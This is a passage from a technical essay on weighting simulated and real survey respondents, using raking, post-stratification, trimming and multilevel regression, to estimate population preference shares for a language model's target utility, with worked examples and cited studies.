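$$w_k = d_k\,\frac{N_g}{\hat{N}_g}$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in the cell and $\hat{N}_g$ is the number that the base weights imply. The 100 personas have equal base weights, so each young urban persona gets a weight of 25/40, or 0.625. The weights in the other cells are 15/10 = 1.5 for young rural personas, 25/20 = 1.25 for old urban ones and 35/30 = 1.17 for old rural ones. The 36 young urban votes for $o_1$ now count as 22.5, and the total comes to 52%. This is the result that quotas would have given, from answers the researcher already had.

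Haziza and Beaumont favour using a single set of weights for every question in a survey. They acknowledge critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, who point out that weights made for one question can give a more precise answer to it. The case for a single set is stronger than usual for a target utility, because varying the weights by question adds another way for the combined choices to form a cycle, as the choices of the farmers, fishers and miners did.

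The main drawback of post-stratification is that it needs an official count for every cell. A table of two sexes, six age groups, 50 states, five ethnic groups and four levels of education has 12,000 cells. Even if a statistics office published that table, 1,000 personas would leave at least 11,000 cells empty.

### Raking cycles through the totals

Raking needs only the total for each variable. In *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, Fienberg credits the method to W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who published it in 1940 for adjusting census tables, although J. Kruithof had used the same calculation for telephone traffic in 1937. Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009) write in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* that the name suggests a gardener smoothing a plot by raking it back and forth in two perpendicular directions.

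In the example, the researcher first multiplies all the young personas' weights by 40/50 and all the old ones' by 60/50, which corrects the totals for age. Cities now hold 56% of the weight instead of 50%, so the next step multiplies urban weights by 50/56 and rural ones by 50/44. This puts age slightly wrong again, and the cycle repeats with smaller and smaller corrections:

| Step | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural | All young | All urban |
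|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Match age | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 40 | 56 |
| Match place | 28.6 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 50 |
| Match age | 30.3 | 9.7 | 20.6 | 39.4 | 40 | 51.0 |
| Match place | 29.8 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 50 |
| Limit | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The raked share for $o_1$ is 56%. Both totals are now right, but this share is still 4 points above the 52% that the true cells give.

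The reason is that each step multiplies a whole age group or a whole type of place by one number. A persona's final weight is therefore an age factor times a place factor. In the example, the age factor is 1 for the young and 4/3 for the old, and the place factor is 3/4 for cities and 1 for the countryside. Let $n_{11}$ and $n_{12}$ be the numbers of young urban and young rural personas, $n_{21}$ and $n_{22}$ the numbers of old ones, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the age factors, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the place factors. Then

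$$\frac{(a_1 b_1 n_{11})(a_2 b_2 n_{22})}{(a_1 b_2 n_{12})(a_2 b_1 n_{21})} = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{22}}{n_{12}\,n_{21}}$$

This quantity is the odds ratio, which measures how strongly two traits go together. Among the personas, the odds of living in a city are 4 to 1 for the young and 2 to 3 for the old, so the ratio is 6. The raking factors cancel in this ratio, so after raking it is still (30 × 40)/(10 × 20) = 6. In the real population it is (25 × 35)/(15 × 25), or about 2.3. The totals can't correct the ratio, because a population with either ratio could have them. Of all the weights that fit the totals, raking produces those closest to the starting weights, by a measure from information theory, and so it keeps the sample's association between age and place.

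Whether that matters depends on the answers. Raking leaves two cells 5 points too large (young urban and old rural) and the other two 5 points too small. The resulting error is

$$0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.04$$

The bracket measures the interaction between age and place, or how much the effect of one on people's choices depends on the other. Moving from the city to the countryside lowers support for $o_1$ by 60 points among the young but raises it by 20 among the old. If the move had the same effect on both groups, the bracket would be zero and raking would give exactly the right answer, however wrong the cell shares were.

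A coin toss assigned parties in the American assembly, so the odds ratio between party and race was 1, apart from chance. Raking to the national totals for party and for race would not correct this, because raking preserves the odds ratio. Hou and Wang (2026) warn more generally, in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, that raking can align a simulated sample's totals while errors in the interactions remain.

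The usual remedy is a compromise between the two methods. Battaglia and colleagues recommend using the whole table for two strongly interacting variables as one of the totals, if the researcher has that table and enough respondents to fill it. For the assembly, this could mean raking on party by race, then on age, then on state.

They say the calculation generally settles after 3 to 10 cycles, but it can take much longer if a category holds less than 1% of the sample, and it will never settle if the totals come from sources that disagree about the size of the population. Only the last variable in the cycle matches exactly when the calculation stops, so they suggest putting the most important one last.

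### What the weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make a result noisier, because it depends more on the few respondents who count the most. The statistician Leslie Kish summarised the loss in 1965 with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the raked personas, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 105.8, so the effective sample size is 10,000/105.8, or about 94. The last column but one gives the total variation distance between the weighted cells and the true ones:

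| Method | Share for $o_1$ | Distance from the true cells, in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60% | 15 | 100 |
| Raking | 56% | 10 | 94 |
| Post-stratification | 52% | 0 | 91 |

In this case, post-stratification widens the margin of error only slightly, from about 9.6 points to 10.3, and removes an error of 8 points. It also lowers the effective sample size by nine respondents. A researcher can make up for that by simulating about ten more personas in the same proportions, which is far easier than finding ten more people to interview. However, a larger effective sample size doesn't make an estimate more accurate if the sample is skewed, and here the unweighted count has the largest effective sample size but also the largest error.

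### Empty cells and oversized weights

If the set had no young rural personas and only the other 90 answered, post-stratification would require dividing by zero. Haziza and Beaumont recommend merging small or empty cells with others, but the result depends on which cells are merged. The share for $o_1$ is 55% if old rural personas stand in for the young rural ones, and 61% if young urban personas do.

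Raking would run without an error. Because the sample has no young country people, raking can make 40% of the total young only by giving all of that weight to young city dwellers, and the cells settle at 40, 0, 10 and 50. Both totals match exactly, and the share is 64%, the highest those totals allow. A researcher who checked only the totals would see nothing wrong. Battaglia and colleagues advise examining the sample's combined categories before raking and considering whether to merge any that fall below about 2%.

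A nearly empty cell causes a different problem. Suppose the set has 48 young urban personas and only two young rural ones, with the old personas as before. Post-stratification gives those two a weight of 7.5 each, and the effective sample size drops to 51. If one of the two changes its answer, the national result moves by 7.5 points.

Trimming limits such weights. The researcher sets a ceiling, lowers any weight above it to that ceiling, and spreads the excess over everyone else. With a ceiling of 3, the effective sample size recovers to 82, but young country people fall from 15% of the total to 6%, and the expected share for $o_1$ rises from 52% to about 54%. Trimming still improves the estimate by the usual standard, which combines bias and random error, because the typical error falls from roughly 7 points to 6.

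Trimming weights is harder to justify for a target utility. If fresh personas answer each question, much of the random error averages out over the thousands of questions behind the ranking, but the trimmed group loses influence on all of them. If the constituency's members have an equal claim to count, greater precision is also a poor reason to remove more than half of one group's weight. Generating more young rural personas would make trimming unnecessary, if the frame contains any.

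Researchers can also build limits into the weighting itself. Haziza and Beaumont mention common ranges, such as half to twice the base weight, or a quarter to four times the base weight. A tighter range increases the risk that no set of weights can match the totals.

### Reweighting a million Korean personas

Song and Hong applied both methods to the Korean Nemotron personas, with the population register for April 2026 as their main reference distribution:

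| Method | Distance | Range of weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.0181 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Raking | 0.0073 | 0.913 to 1.093 | about 998,300 |
| Post-stratification | 0 | 0.874 to 1.235 | about 997,900 |

Raking therefore removed three-fifths of the distance, and post-stratification removed all of it, as it must when no cell is empty. Neither cost much precision. The weights all lie well inside the range of 0.7 to 1.5 that South Korea's rules for election polls allow. (The 100-persona example would break those rules, because its young urban weight is 0.625.)

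The 0.0073 that remained after raking is the same kind of error as the 4 points in the small example, a mismatch in how sex, age and province combine. To check whether chance could explain it, Song and Hong drew a million imaginary records from the official distribution and raked them, repeating this 10,000 times. The distance nearly always fell between 0.0042 and 0.0054. The personas' distance is above that range, so the mismatch is real, but at 0.73 points it is small, roughly the margin of error of a survey with about 18,000 respondents.

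Raking also made the match depend much less on the date of the official figures. Across 19 monthly versions of the register from April 2023 to April 2026, the distance between the unweighted personas and the register ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222. When Song and Hong raked the personas to each month's totals, it ranged only from 0.0067 to 0.0094. A developer can therefore keep an old set of personas reasonably current on these three variables by downloading new totals and recalculating the weights. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, raking reduced the distance only from 0.0056 to 0.0054, because the personas already matched that population about as well as chance allows.

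Even a million personas leave some cells empty if the cells are small enough. With five-year age groups there are 544 cells, one of them empty, and with single years of age there are 2,754, of which 25 are empty. Most researchers will also use far fewer than a million personas. The smallest of the original 204 cells has 246 personas, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain on average about 0.25 personas from that cell, and usually none. Song and Hong therefore advise anyone who draws a smaller sample to check the weights again.

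The weights correct only the variables used to compute them. Marital status, education, occupation and the written descriptions can stay as wrong as they were.

### Weights from a personality test

Demographic weights can improve a result only to the extent that demographics explain people's answers, and demographics often explain little. Song and Hong cite a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Some researchers therefore weight personas on something closer to how people think.

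*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compares personas with real people by personality. The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, had a language model summarise bloggers' posts as short descriptions of the bloggers, and kept over 160,000 of these as personas. A model then took the role of each persona and answered a standard questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and emotional stability. The researchers compared these answers with those of about a million real people from 223 countries and regions, who were not a random sample of humanity.

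The first stage is importance sampling. Each persona $i$, with questionnaire answers $x_i$, gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\hat{r}_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat{r}_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

where the two $\hat{r}$ are smoothed estimates of how common such answers are among real people and among personas. If answers like these are twice as common among people as among personas, the weight is 2. This is the same division as in post-stratification, with smooth curves in place of cells. The researchers drew personas with probabilities proportional to these weights. In a second stage they used optimal transport, a method of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to favour personas whose answers lay close to those of real people.

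On the Big Five questionnaire, Hu and colleagues report errors 49.8%, 37.9% and 45.1% lower than the best rival persona set, depending on which of three models answered. Part of this advantage came from the blogs, since a random, unweighted draw from the same pool had an average error of 0.2577, compared with 0.3825 for the best public set. Weighting cut the error by about another third, to 0.1715.

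On three other psychological tests that played no part in the weighting, the error was at least 32% below the best rival's. This is better evidence than the match to the questionnaire used for weighting, which is expected. The gain was smaller on a survey of young Americans' risky behaviour and on World Values Survey questions in three regions. The overall error there was 19.1% below that of AlignX, a public persona set, after the researchers also selected and rewrote personas to suit each group. The smaller figure is probably more relevant, because questions about values are closer than a personality test to the information needed for a target utility.

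These weights, unlike census weights, come from comparing real people's answers with a model's answers in character, so they depend on how the model plays the personas as well as on the mix of personas. If the model plays everyone as too agreeable, the method will give disagreeable personas more weight until the totals look right. That may well produce better predictions, but a persona's weight no longer measures how many people resemble it.

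### Weights from answers already known

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, go further and do without demographics in the weighting altogether. They start by generating up to 300 simulated respondents with varied ideologies, dispositions and habits of thought, adding more of the kinds that produce diverse answers. Then they look for weights that make these respondents' combined answers match the published results of a real survey:

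$$\min_{w} \sum_i \sum_k \left(r_{ik} - \sum_j w_j\, d_{j,ik}\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of real people who gave answer $k$ to question $i$, and $d_{j,ik}$ is 1 if simulated respondent $j$ gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The last term, a lasso penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the researchers choose its strength $\alpha$ by testing. Another penalty keeps the predicted shares for each question adding up to about one.

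They fitted the weights on 85% of the questions in each of 14 surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and predicted the answers to the rest. The average squared error was 0.014, a typical miss of about 12 percentage points in the share giving an answer. When they applied the same fitting to profiles that a model had invented from the survey's topic alone, the squared error was 0.025 (about 16 points), and with the census-based personas of Castricato and colleagues it was 0.029 (about 17 points). The census-based personas did worst despite their realistic demographics, apparently because their answers varied too little for any weighting to reproduce the public's.

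On a survey about science, replacing the weights with a plain average raised the squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, roughly doubling the typical error from 9 points to 18.

Wang and colleagues took simulated respondents generated for the United States and refitted only their weights to match World Values Survey answers from Hong Kong. On average, the reweighted US respondents predicted Hong Kong's remaining answers better than respondents generated for Hong Kong did. But the Hong Kong respondents more often came closer on the questions where the two places differ most. Reweighting changes how much each existing view counts and can't add views that nobody in the pool holds.

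Fitted weights are harder to defend as a way of counting people. The formula as stated allows negative weights, which would make a respondent's support for an outcome count against it. Haziza and Beaumont note that users of ordinary surveys usually find negative weights unacceptable. Different sets of respondents and weights can also fit the known answers equally well but give different results for a new question.

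Simulated respondents can also match the totals for each question while holding unrealistic combinations of views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested this on two surveys. Calibrating simulated answers to the known totals brought the respondents closer to real ones than a baseline that drew each answer independently, but a simple statistical model of how answers go together did better. These combinations don't affect a single preference share, but they matter when a developer reweights the same respondents for a new population, because changing the weight of people who hold one view also changes the support for every other view they hold.

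The method also needs real answers to start from. Wang and colleagues designed it to predict new questions within a survey, not across surveys. When they fitted the weights on general, religious and ethical questions and predicted political and cultural ones, the method did nearly as well as a model that others had trained on over 30 times as much data. This suggests that some of the fit carries over from one subject to another. The assembly's outcomes are further from the survey data, because no survey has asked the public to choose between outcomes such as an asteroid impact and a kayak for an AI.

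## When does multilevel regression help?

Post-stratification fails when a cell is empty, and raking avoids this problem only by ignoring most of the information in the combined categories. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate an answer for every cell, including those with few or no respondents. The researcher then averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

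Multilevel regression helps when a survey has too few respondents in each group, which happens quickly as the groups become more specific. John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign used a program nicknamed the People Machine, which sorted American voters into 480 types such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". A survey of 1,000 people would average about two respondents per type. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) calls this the sparse cell problem and describes multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) as the state-of-the-art remedy.

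The method goes back to *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997), which used a multilevel model to handle many more cells. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied it to national polls before the US presidential elections of 1988 and 1992, estimating opinion in each state and checking the estimates against the state's actual vote. Warshaw and Rodden (2010) extended the approach from states to smaller districts. According to *Introduction to MRP*, pollsters call the method Mister P and also use it to correct unrepresentative surveys.

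### A model for each cell, then an average

Suppose the cells combine sex, age group and state. The first step models the share $p_g$ of people in cell $g$ who choose $o_1$:

$$\log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sex}_g + u_{\text{age}(g)} + v_{\text{state}(g)}$$

$$u \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2), \qquad v \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when the share is 50% and about 0.85 when it is 70%. This keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. On the right, $\alpha$ is a baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of sex, and $u$ and $v$ are the effects of each age group and each state. The second line makes the model multilevel by treating the age effects as draws from one bell curve and the state effects as draws from another. The model estimates the width of each curve from the data. If the sample contains three old women from Wyoming, the model estimates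 their cell from those three and from old people, women and Wyoming residents in general.

The second step is ordinary post-stratification, with the model's estimates in place of the raw shares:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_g N_g\,\hat{p}_g}{\sum_g N_g}$$

A researcher therefore still needs the official count $N_g$ for every cell.

A model can estimate an empty cell badly. In the earlier example of 100 personas, 90% of young city dwellers chose $o_1$, as did 30% of old city dwellers and 50% of old country people. Suppose the set has no young country people and the researcher fits separate effects for age and place, without pooling. Among the old, living in the countryside multiplies the odds of choosing $o_1$ by 7/3. The model applies the same ratio to the young, whose odds in the city are 9 to 1, and gets odds of 21 to 1. It therefore estimates that 95% of young country people choose $o_1$, when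 the real share was 30%. The estimate for the whole population becomes 62% instead of the correct 52%, which is worse than the 55% that comes from merging young country people with old country people. A term for the interaction between age and place would prevent the error, but the data can't determine that term while the cell is empty.

### How much does a small cell borrow?

*Partial pooling* means moving each cell's estimate part of the way towards what the rest of the sample suggests. A simplified version, which works with shares directly and has a single overall mean, makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

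$$\hat{p}_g = \lambda_g\,\bar{y}_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\mu, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{n_g/\sigma^2}{n_g/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

In this formula $\bar{y}_g$ is the share among the cell's $n_g$ respondents, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's answer, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between cells. The weight $\lambda_g$ is the fraction of the estimate that comes from the cell's own respondents.

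Let 80% of a cell's respondents choose $o_1$ when the overall mean is 50%. Let the response variance be 0.25, as it is for an evenly split yes-or-no question, and the between-cell variance 0.01, so that cells typically differ from the mean by 10 points. With five respondents, $\lambda_g$ is 20/(20 + 100), or one sixth, and the estimate is 55%. More respondents bring it closer to 80%:

| Respondents in the cell | Fraction from the cell's own answers | Estimate |
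|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 55% |
| 25 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 79% |

Five people are weak evidence, which is why the estimate moves so far, from four votes out of five down to 55%. Across many cells with five respondents each, the raw shares would typically be off by 22 points and the pooled estimates by 9. The multilevel model estimates how much to pool, so the researcher doesn't have to choose, as the guide to the statistical software Stan explains. If cells differ greatly, $\tau^2$ is large and each cell's estimate stays closer to its raw share.

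Multilevel regression reduces the average error across all cells, but it increases the error for a small group with unusual views. If true support in the five-person cell is 80%, the pooled estimate will average 55%, which is 25 points too low. The raw share would miss by about 18 points, in either direction. For an opinion poll that publishes one figure, the pooled estimate is usually still the sensible choice, because nobody knows in advance which cells are unusual.

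In a target utility, pooling has the same drawback as trimming weights. Random errors largely average out over the questions, but the error from pooling does not, because pooling pulls the group's estimated answers towards everyone else's on each question where they differ. If the group is 2% of the constituency, it keeps its official weight of 2%, but its own answers get only a sixth of that weight.

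Pooling one such group moves the overall preference share by only half a point, but the effect grows when many small groups share an unusual view. Suppose such groups make up 20% of the population and support $o_1$ at 80%, while the other 80% of the population, in well-sampled cells, supports it at 42.5%. The true overall share is then 50%. Pooling lowers the estimate for the small groups to 55% and the total to 45%, so a language model that should be indifferent learns a mild preference for $o_2$. A researcher can reduce this error by adding a trait the small groups share, such as religion, to the regression, so that their estimates are pooled mainly with each other. This only works if both the survey and the census record that trait.

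### Smoothing simulated answers alone

A developer can use MRP on answers from simulated respondents, from a small sample of real people, or from both. Using it on simulated answers alone is the simplest option and helps the least.

The main reason to pool is that cells have few respondents, and with simulated respondents that happens only if the sampling frame is small. When a cell has 1,000 personas, pooling only moves the estimate from the raw share of 80% to 79%. Mazeika and colleagues' assembly, however, had only six respondents per question. With the variances above, a lone respondent from a cell would contribute 4% of that cell's estimate, and the rest would come from an overall mean based on just six votes. Multilevel regression would need to share information between questions as well as between cells to be of much use there.

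Pooling could still help by shrinking differences that the simulation exaggerates, but the exaggeration also weakens the pooling. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. The multilevel model uses the same simulated answers to estimate how much cells differ, and it pools less when they seem to differ more. If the simulation doubles the typical difference between cells from 10 points to 20, the estimate for the five-person cell rises from 55% to 63%.

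Other evidence suggests that removing a simulation's group differences entirely would often improve it. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. That average came from real people, so a developer with only simulated respondents can't use it. The models also exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, so there is no single direction in which to correct them.

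*Do richer personas improve LLM survey simulation?* (2026), by Gordon and colleagues at Prolific, tested MRP directly on a simulation. The team surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters and also had an AI interview them. They then simulated the same survey with increasing amounts of information about the participants, and applied the same MRP procedure to the simulated respondents and the human sample. According to Kim's summary, the study covered 21 questions, and post-stratification did not change the remaining error in the simulated answers.

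Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that a model predicted how the public's answers would divide better when asked directly than when it answered as 996 individuals with demographic profiles. The individual profiles roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, because personas converged on the stereotypical answer for their group. Adding interview transcripts halved this loss of variety but didn't beat asking directly. Asking each persona for the probability of each answer, instead of forcing it to choose one, cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method matched the public's answers as closely as a second sample of real people did.

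It makes sense that MRP couldn't remove the rest, because reweighting changes the demographic mix, which wasn't the main problem. The simulated people were modelled on the 996 participants, so their mix was already about as good as the human sample's.

Gordon also observed that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at picking the most popular answer. Such a method might satisfy a pollster who only wants to predict the winner, but getting the shares wrong would be a serious fault in a target utility, since the model trains on them. If real people divide 60 to 40 and simulated ones 95 to 5, the same outcome wins, but the Thurstonian gap between the outcomes grows from 0.25 standard deviations to 1.64. Mazeika and colleagues also took one forced vote from each persona, so asking for probabilities would be an easy change to try.

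### Estimating from a small sample of real people

MRP has a much stronger record when human answers are scarce. Kim compared ten ways of estimating the share of people in each cell who use a given media service, using data from 8,675 people in the 2024 wave of the Korea Media Panel Survey. Sex and seven age groups defined the fourteen cells. Kim treated the rates in the full survey as the truth, drew small samples of 50 to 800 people from it, and measured how far each method's estimates were from those rates. In each setting, Kim tested every method on the same 200 random draws.

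Kim also ran a harder test, which removed each cell in turn from the small sample and used every method to estimate it. Kim had registered the methods and the rules for judging them in August 2026, before the main run but after a pilot with 100 respondents. Kim therefore treats the predictions as fixed in advance but doesn't call the tests confirmatory.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for the six services that all three waves of the survey asked about. For methods that use simulated answers, it shows the version based on EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG:

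| Method | All cells seen, 50 people | All cells seen, 100 people | All cells seen, 800 people | Unseen cell, 50 people | Unseen cell, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Direct estimate from each cell's respondents | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Raking | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Linear regression on age and sex | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
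| Pooling towards one overall mean | 10.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of the whole sample for every cell | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous survey wave, unchanged | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Previous wave, updated with the sample | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Simulated answers, corrected for bias | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Simulated answers, updated with the sample | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

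With 100 people, MRP was as accurate as direct estimation would be with about 384. Kim got this figure by fitting a curve to the direct estimator's errors at the five sample sizes. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up between 200 and 400 people, but MRP was still ahead by 1.7 points at 800.

Raking hardly differed from direct estimation because raking on sex and age gives everyone in a cell the same adjustment, which cancels out when the cell's rate is calculated. Kim added education to the raking totals so that the adjustment could vary within a cell, but raking still made almost no difference.

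The previous year's survey beat every other method at sample sizes of 50 and 100, but it had 9,699 respondents and Kim counted it as free. When Kim drew an equally small sample from that survey, it did worse than MRP at every size. Still, a developer who already has a large recent survey of real people should use it.

The fourfold saving in sample size applies to estimates for individual cells. Kim scored the cells themselves, so the second step of MRP, averaging over the population, wasn't needed. A random sample of 100 people estimates a national share with a standard error of about 5 points, and pooling the cells wouldn't make that estimate as accurate as one from a sample of 384. The saving matters when a developer needs each cell's preferences, for example to recalculate the target for a different constituency.

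Pooling also reduced the largest errors for cells that appeared in the sample. With 50 people, the largest error was 38.9 points for MRP and 78.2 for the direct estimate. So, at least in these data, pooling posed less risk to unusual groups than tiny samples did. But the groups differed by sex and age, and use of digital services tends to change steadily with age, which suits the model. Kim cites Buttice and Highton's 2013 comparison of 89 political issues, in which MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample.

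### Putting real and simulated answers together

A developer who has a few hundred real answers and any number of simulated ones would like to use both. One approach, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) calls rectification, starts with the simulated average and corrects it by the average error measured on real people:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_i\right)$$

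The first sum covers $N$ simulated answers $\hat{y}_j$. The second covers $n$ people who answered for themselves, and compares each real answer $y_i$ with the model's prediction for the same person. With enough simulated answers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second sum, so the method helps if the individual predictions are good. The study used 100 real respondents and measured the gain as extra effective sample size, so a gain of 50% means the estimate was as precise as one from 150 real respondents alone.

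Suppose a question divides people evenly and the model predicts 80% of individuals correctly, with its mistakes equally common in both directions. The variance of a single error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a single answer, so the 100 people give an estimate as precise as 125 people would without the simulation. If the model is right about only 70% of individuals, the variance is 0.30 and the equivalent number falls to 83, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulation. A simulation with an accurate average can still be a poor basis for this correction if it predicts individuals poorly.

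Rectification estimates one figure for the population. It is harder to estimate a cell that has no real respondents. For such cells, Kim found that the method of attaching the simulated answers mattered more than the model that produced them. The answers came from the panel in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, for which EXAONE and Google's Gemini each played around 8,000 personas.

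Kim first used each cell's simulated rate as a prior, a starting estimate that real answers then update. If $p_{0g}$ is the simulated rate, $\kappa$ is the number of real respondents it counts as, and $y_g$ of the cell's $n_g$ real respondents use the service, the updated estimate is

$$\hat{p}_g = \frac{y_g + \kappa\,p_{0g}}{n_g + \kappa}$$

If a simulated rate of 30% counts as 20 people and six of ten real respondents use the service, the estimate moves to (6 + 6)/30, or 40%. If the cell has no real respondents, both $y_g$ and $n_g$ are zero and the estimate stays at 30%, regardless of the responses in other cells. In Kim's test, the error on unseen cells was 14.42 points with 50 real people and 14.43 with 800. Giving every unseen cell the average of the real sample would have been more accurate in both cases, much as Ratto found for North American surveys.

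The previous wave had just as little effect when Kim used it as a prior, but it did no harm there because its rates were already accurate.

The next approach measured the simulation's bias in the cells that had real respondents, fitted a straight line to that bias by age, and subtracted the fitted bias from every cell. This reduced the error on unseen cells to 9.5 points with 50 people. With 100 people, the same correction raised the error of the accurate previous wave from 3.7 points to 5.6, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. It began to help only at the larger sample sizes.

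With 50 real people, the corrected EXAONE answers beat MRP on unseen cells in 92.5% of draws, by 1.6 points on average, which narrowly failed the test Kim had registered. Two of the fourteen cells were teenagers, who are mostly missing from the persona source. Without those cells, the advantage grew to 2.5 points and passed the test. It then shrank to 1.0 points, and became uncertain, when Kim strengthened the MRP model by sharing information between neighbouring age groups and letting the effect of sex vary with age. From 400 people, ordinary MRP was clearly better with or without the teenagers.

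After the registered comparison, Kim tried putting the simulated answers inside the multilevel model as a covariate, one more piece of information for predicting each cell:

$$\log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sex}_g + u_{\text{age}(g)} + \gamma\,(s_g - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_g$ is the log odds of the simulated rate in cell $g$ and $\bar{s}$ is its average over the cells. The model estimates $\gamma$, the weight on the simulated pattern, from the real respondents. If the pattern is useless, $\gamma$ should be close to zero and the model is nearly ordinary MRP. If the simulation puts every cell 20 points too high but ranks the cells correctly, the pattern still helps.

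With the Gemini answers, this reduced MRP's error on unseen cells from 11.1 points to 8.3 with 50 people, by 2.1 points with 100, and by less than one point with 800. The EXAONE answers reduced the error by less than a point, even though they had been the better ones under bias correction. Only Gemini's answers improved on the strengthened MRP. Kim calls all these results exploratory, and they cover only one country's media habits. The survey also still had people similar to those in the unseen cells. When it lost women in their seventies, for example, it kept men of that age.

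I think the most promising role for simulated respondents in Kim's study is as a covariate, because real answers determine how much influence the simulated ones have. This role requires a human sample, since $\gamma$ can't be determined without one.

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, use a language model to classify real people rather than to simulate respondents. The model infers social media users' demographics and votes from what they posted before the 2020 US election, and MRP then turns these labels into estimates of each state's vote. The model can mislabel a user, but unlike an invented respondent's answers, its labels can be checked, and people who read the same accounts tended to agree with them.

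### Intervals that are too narrow

MRP also produces an uncertainty interval around each estimate. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. In Kim's comparison over all eight services in the survey, MRP's intervals contained it 85.8% of the time with 50 people and 81.9% with 800. More data made the intervals narrower, but errors in the model's assumptions stayed the same size. Part of the shortfall may instead have arisen because Kim fitted the model to unweighted answers and scored it against weighted ones.

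With 100 people, the intervals' coverage was only 68% in the quarter of cells where usage was closest to 0% or 100%. Coverage was also poor when Kim used 2024 answers to estimate 2025 rates, falling from 69% with 50 people to 52% with 800. Adding simulated answers as a covariate didn't fix the problem. A developer who used these intervals to decide which preferences were certain enough to train on would accept too many, particularly where a group looked nearly unanimous.

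### From opinions to a ranking

These studies estimate opinions, votes and habits, not a target utility for a language model. A ranking would be harder to produce because MRP sets the amount of pooling separately for each question. A small group might count almost fully on one choice and hardly at all on the next, and the combined choices could then form a cycle, as they can when a researcher changes the weights by question.

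Collecting the human answers would also be a large job, though perhaps a feasible one. Putting each of the assembly's 12,746 questions to 100 people would take about 1.3 million answers, or 100 answers each from 12,746 people. A researcher would probably need far fewer if they pooled the utilities of the 373 outcomes instead of the shares for thousands of pairs. Each cell would then have one consistent ranking, and so would any fixed weighted average of the cells. But the researcher would have to decide how to compare one group's scale with another's, since forced choices don't measure how strongly anyone holds a preference.

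## How far can a change of weights move the target utility?

Quotas, raking and multilevel regression can each give a different preference share from the same simulated answers. A developer can calculate how much the choice of weights could matter before refitting anything, because the effect of changing them has a fairly simple upper limit.

### The largest possible shift

Suppose a researcher replaces the weights $w_g$ with new weights $w'_g$ and leaves every answer alone. The preference share for $o_1$ then changes by

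$$p' - p = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,p_g$$

Hou and Wang use the same sum for the part of a simulated survey's error that comes from having the wrong mix of profiles. Both sets of weights add up to one, so some cells lose exactly as much weight as others gain. The amount that changes hands is the total variation distance between the two sets, $T$. The share moves furthest if all of that weight passes between the cell with the lowest support for $o_1$ and the cell with the highest, so

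$$|p' - p| \le T\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

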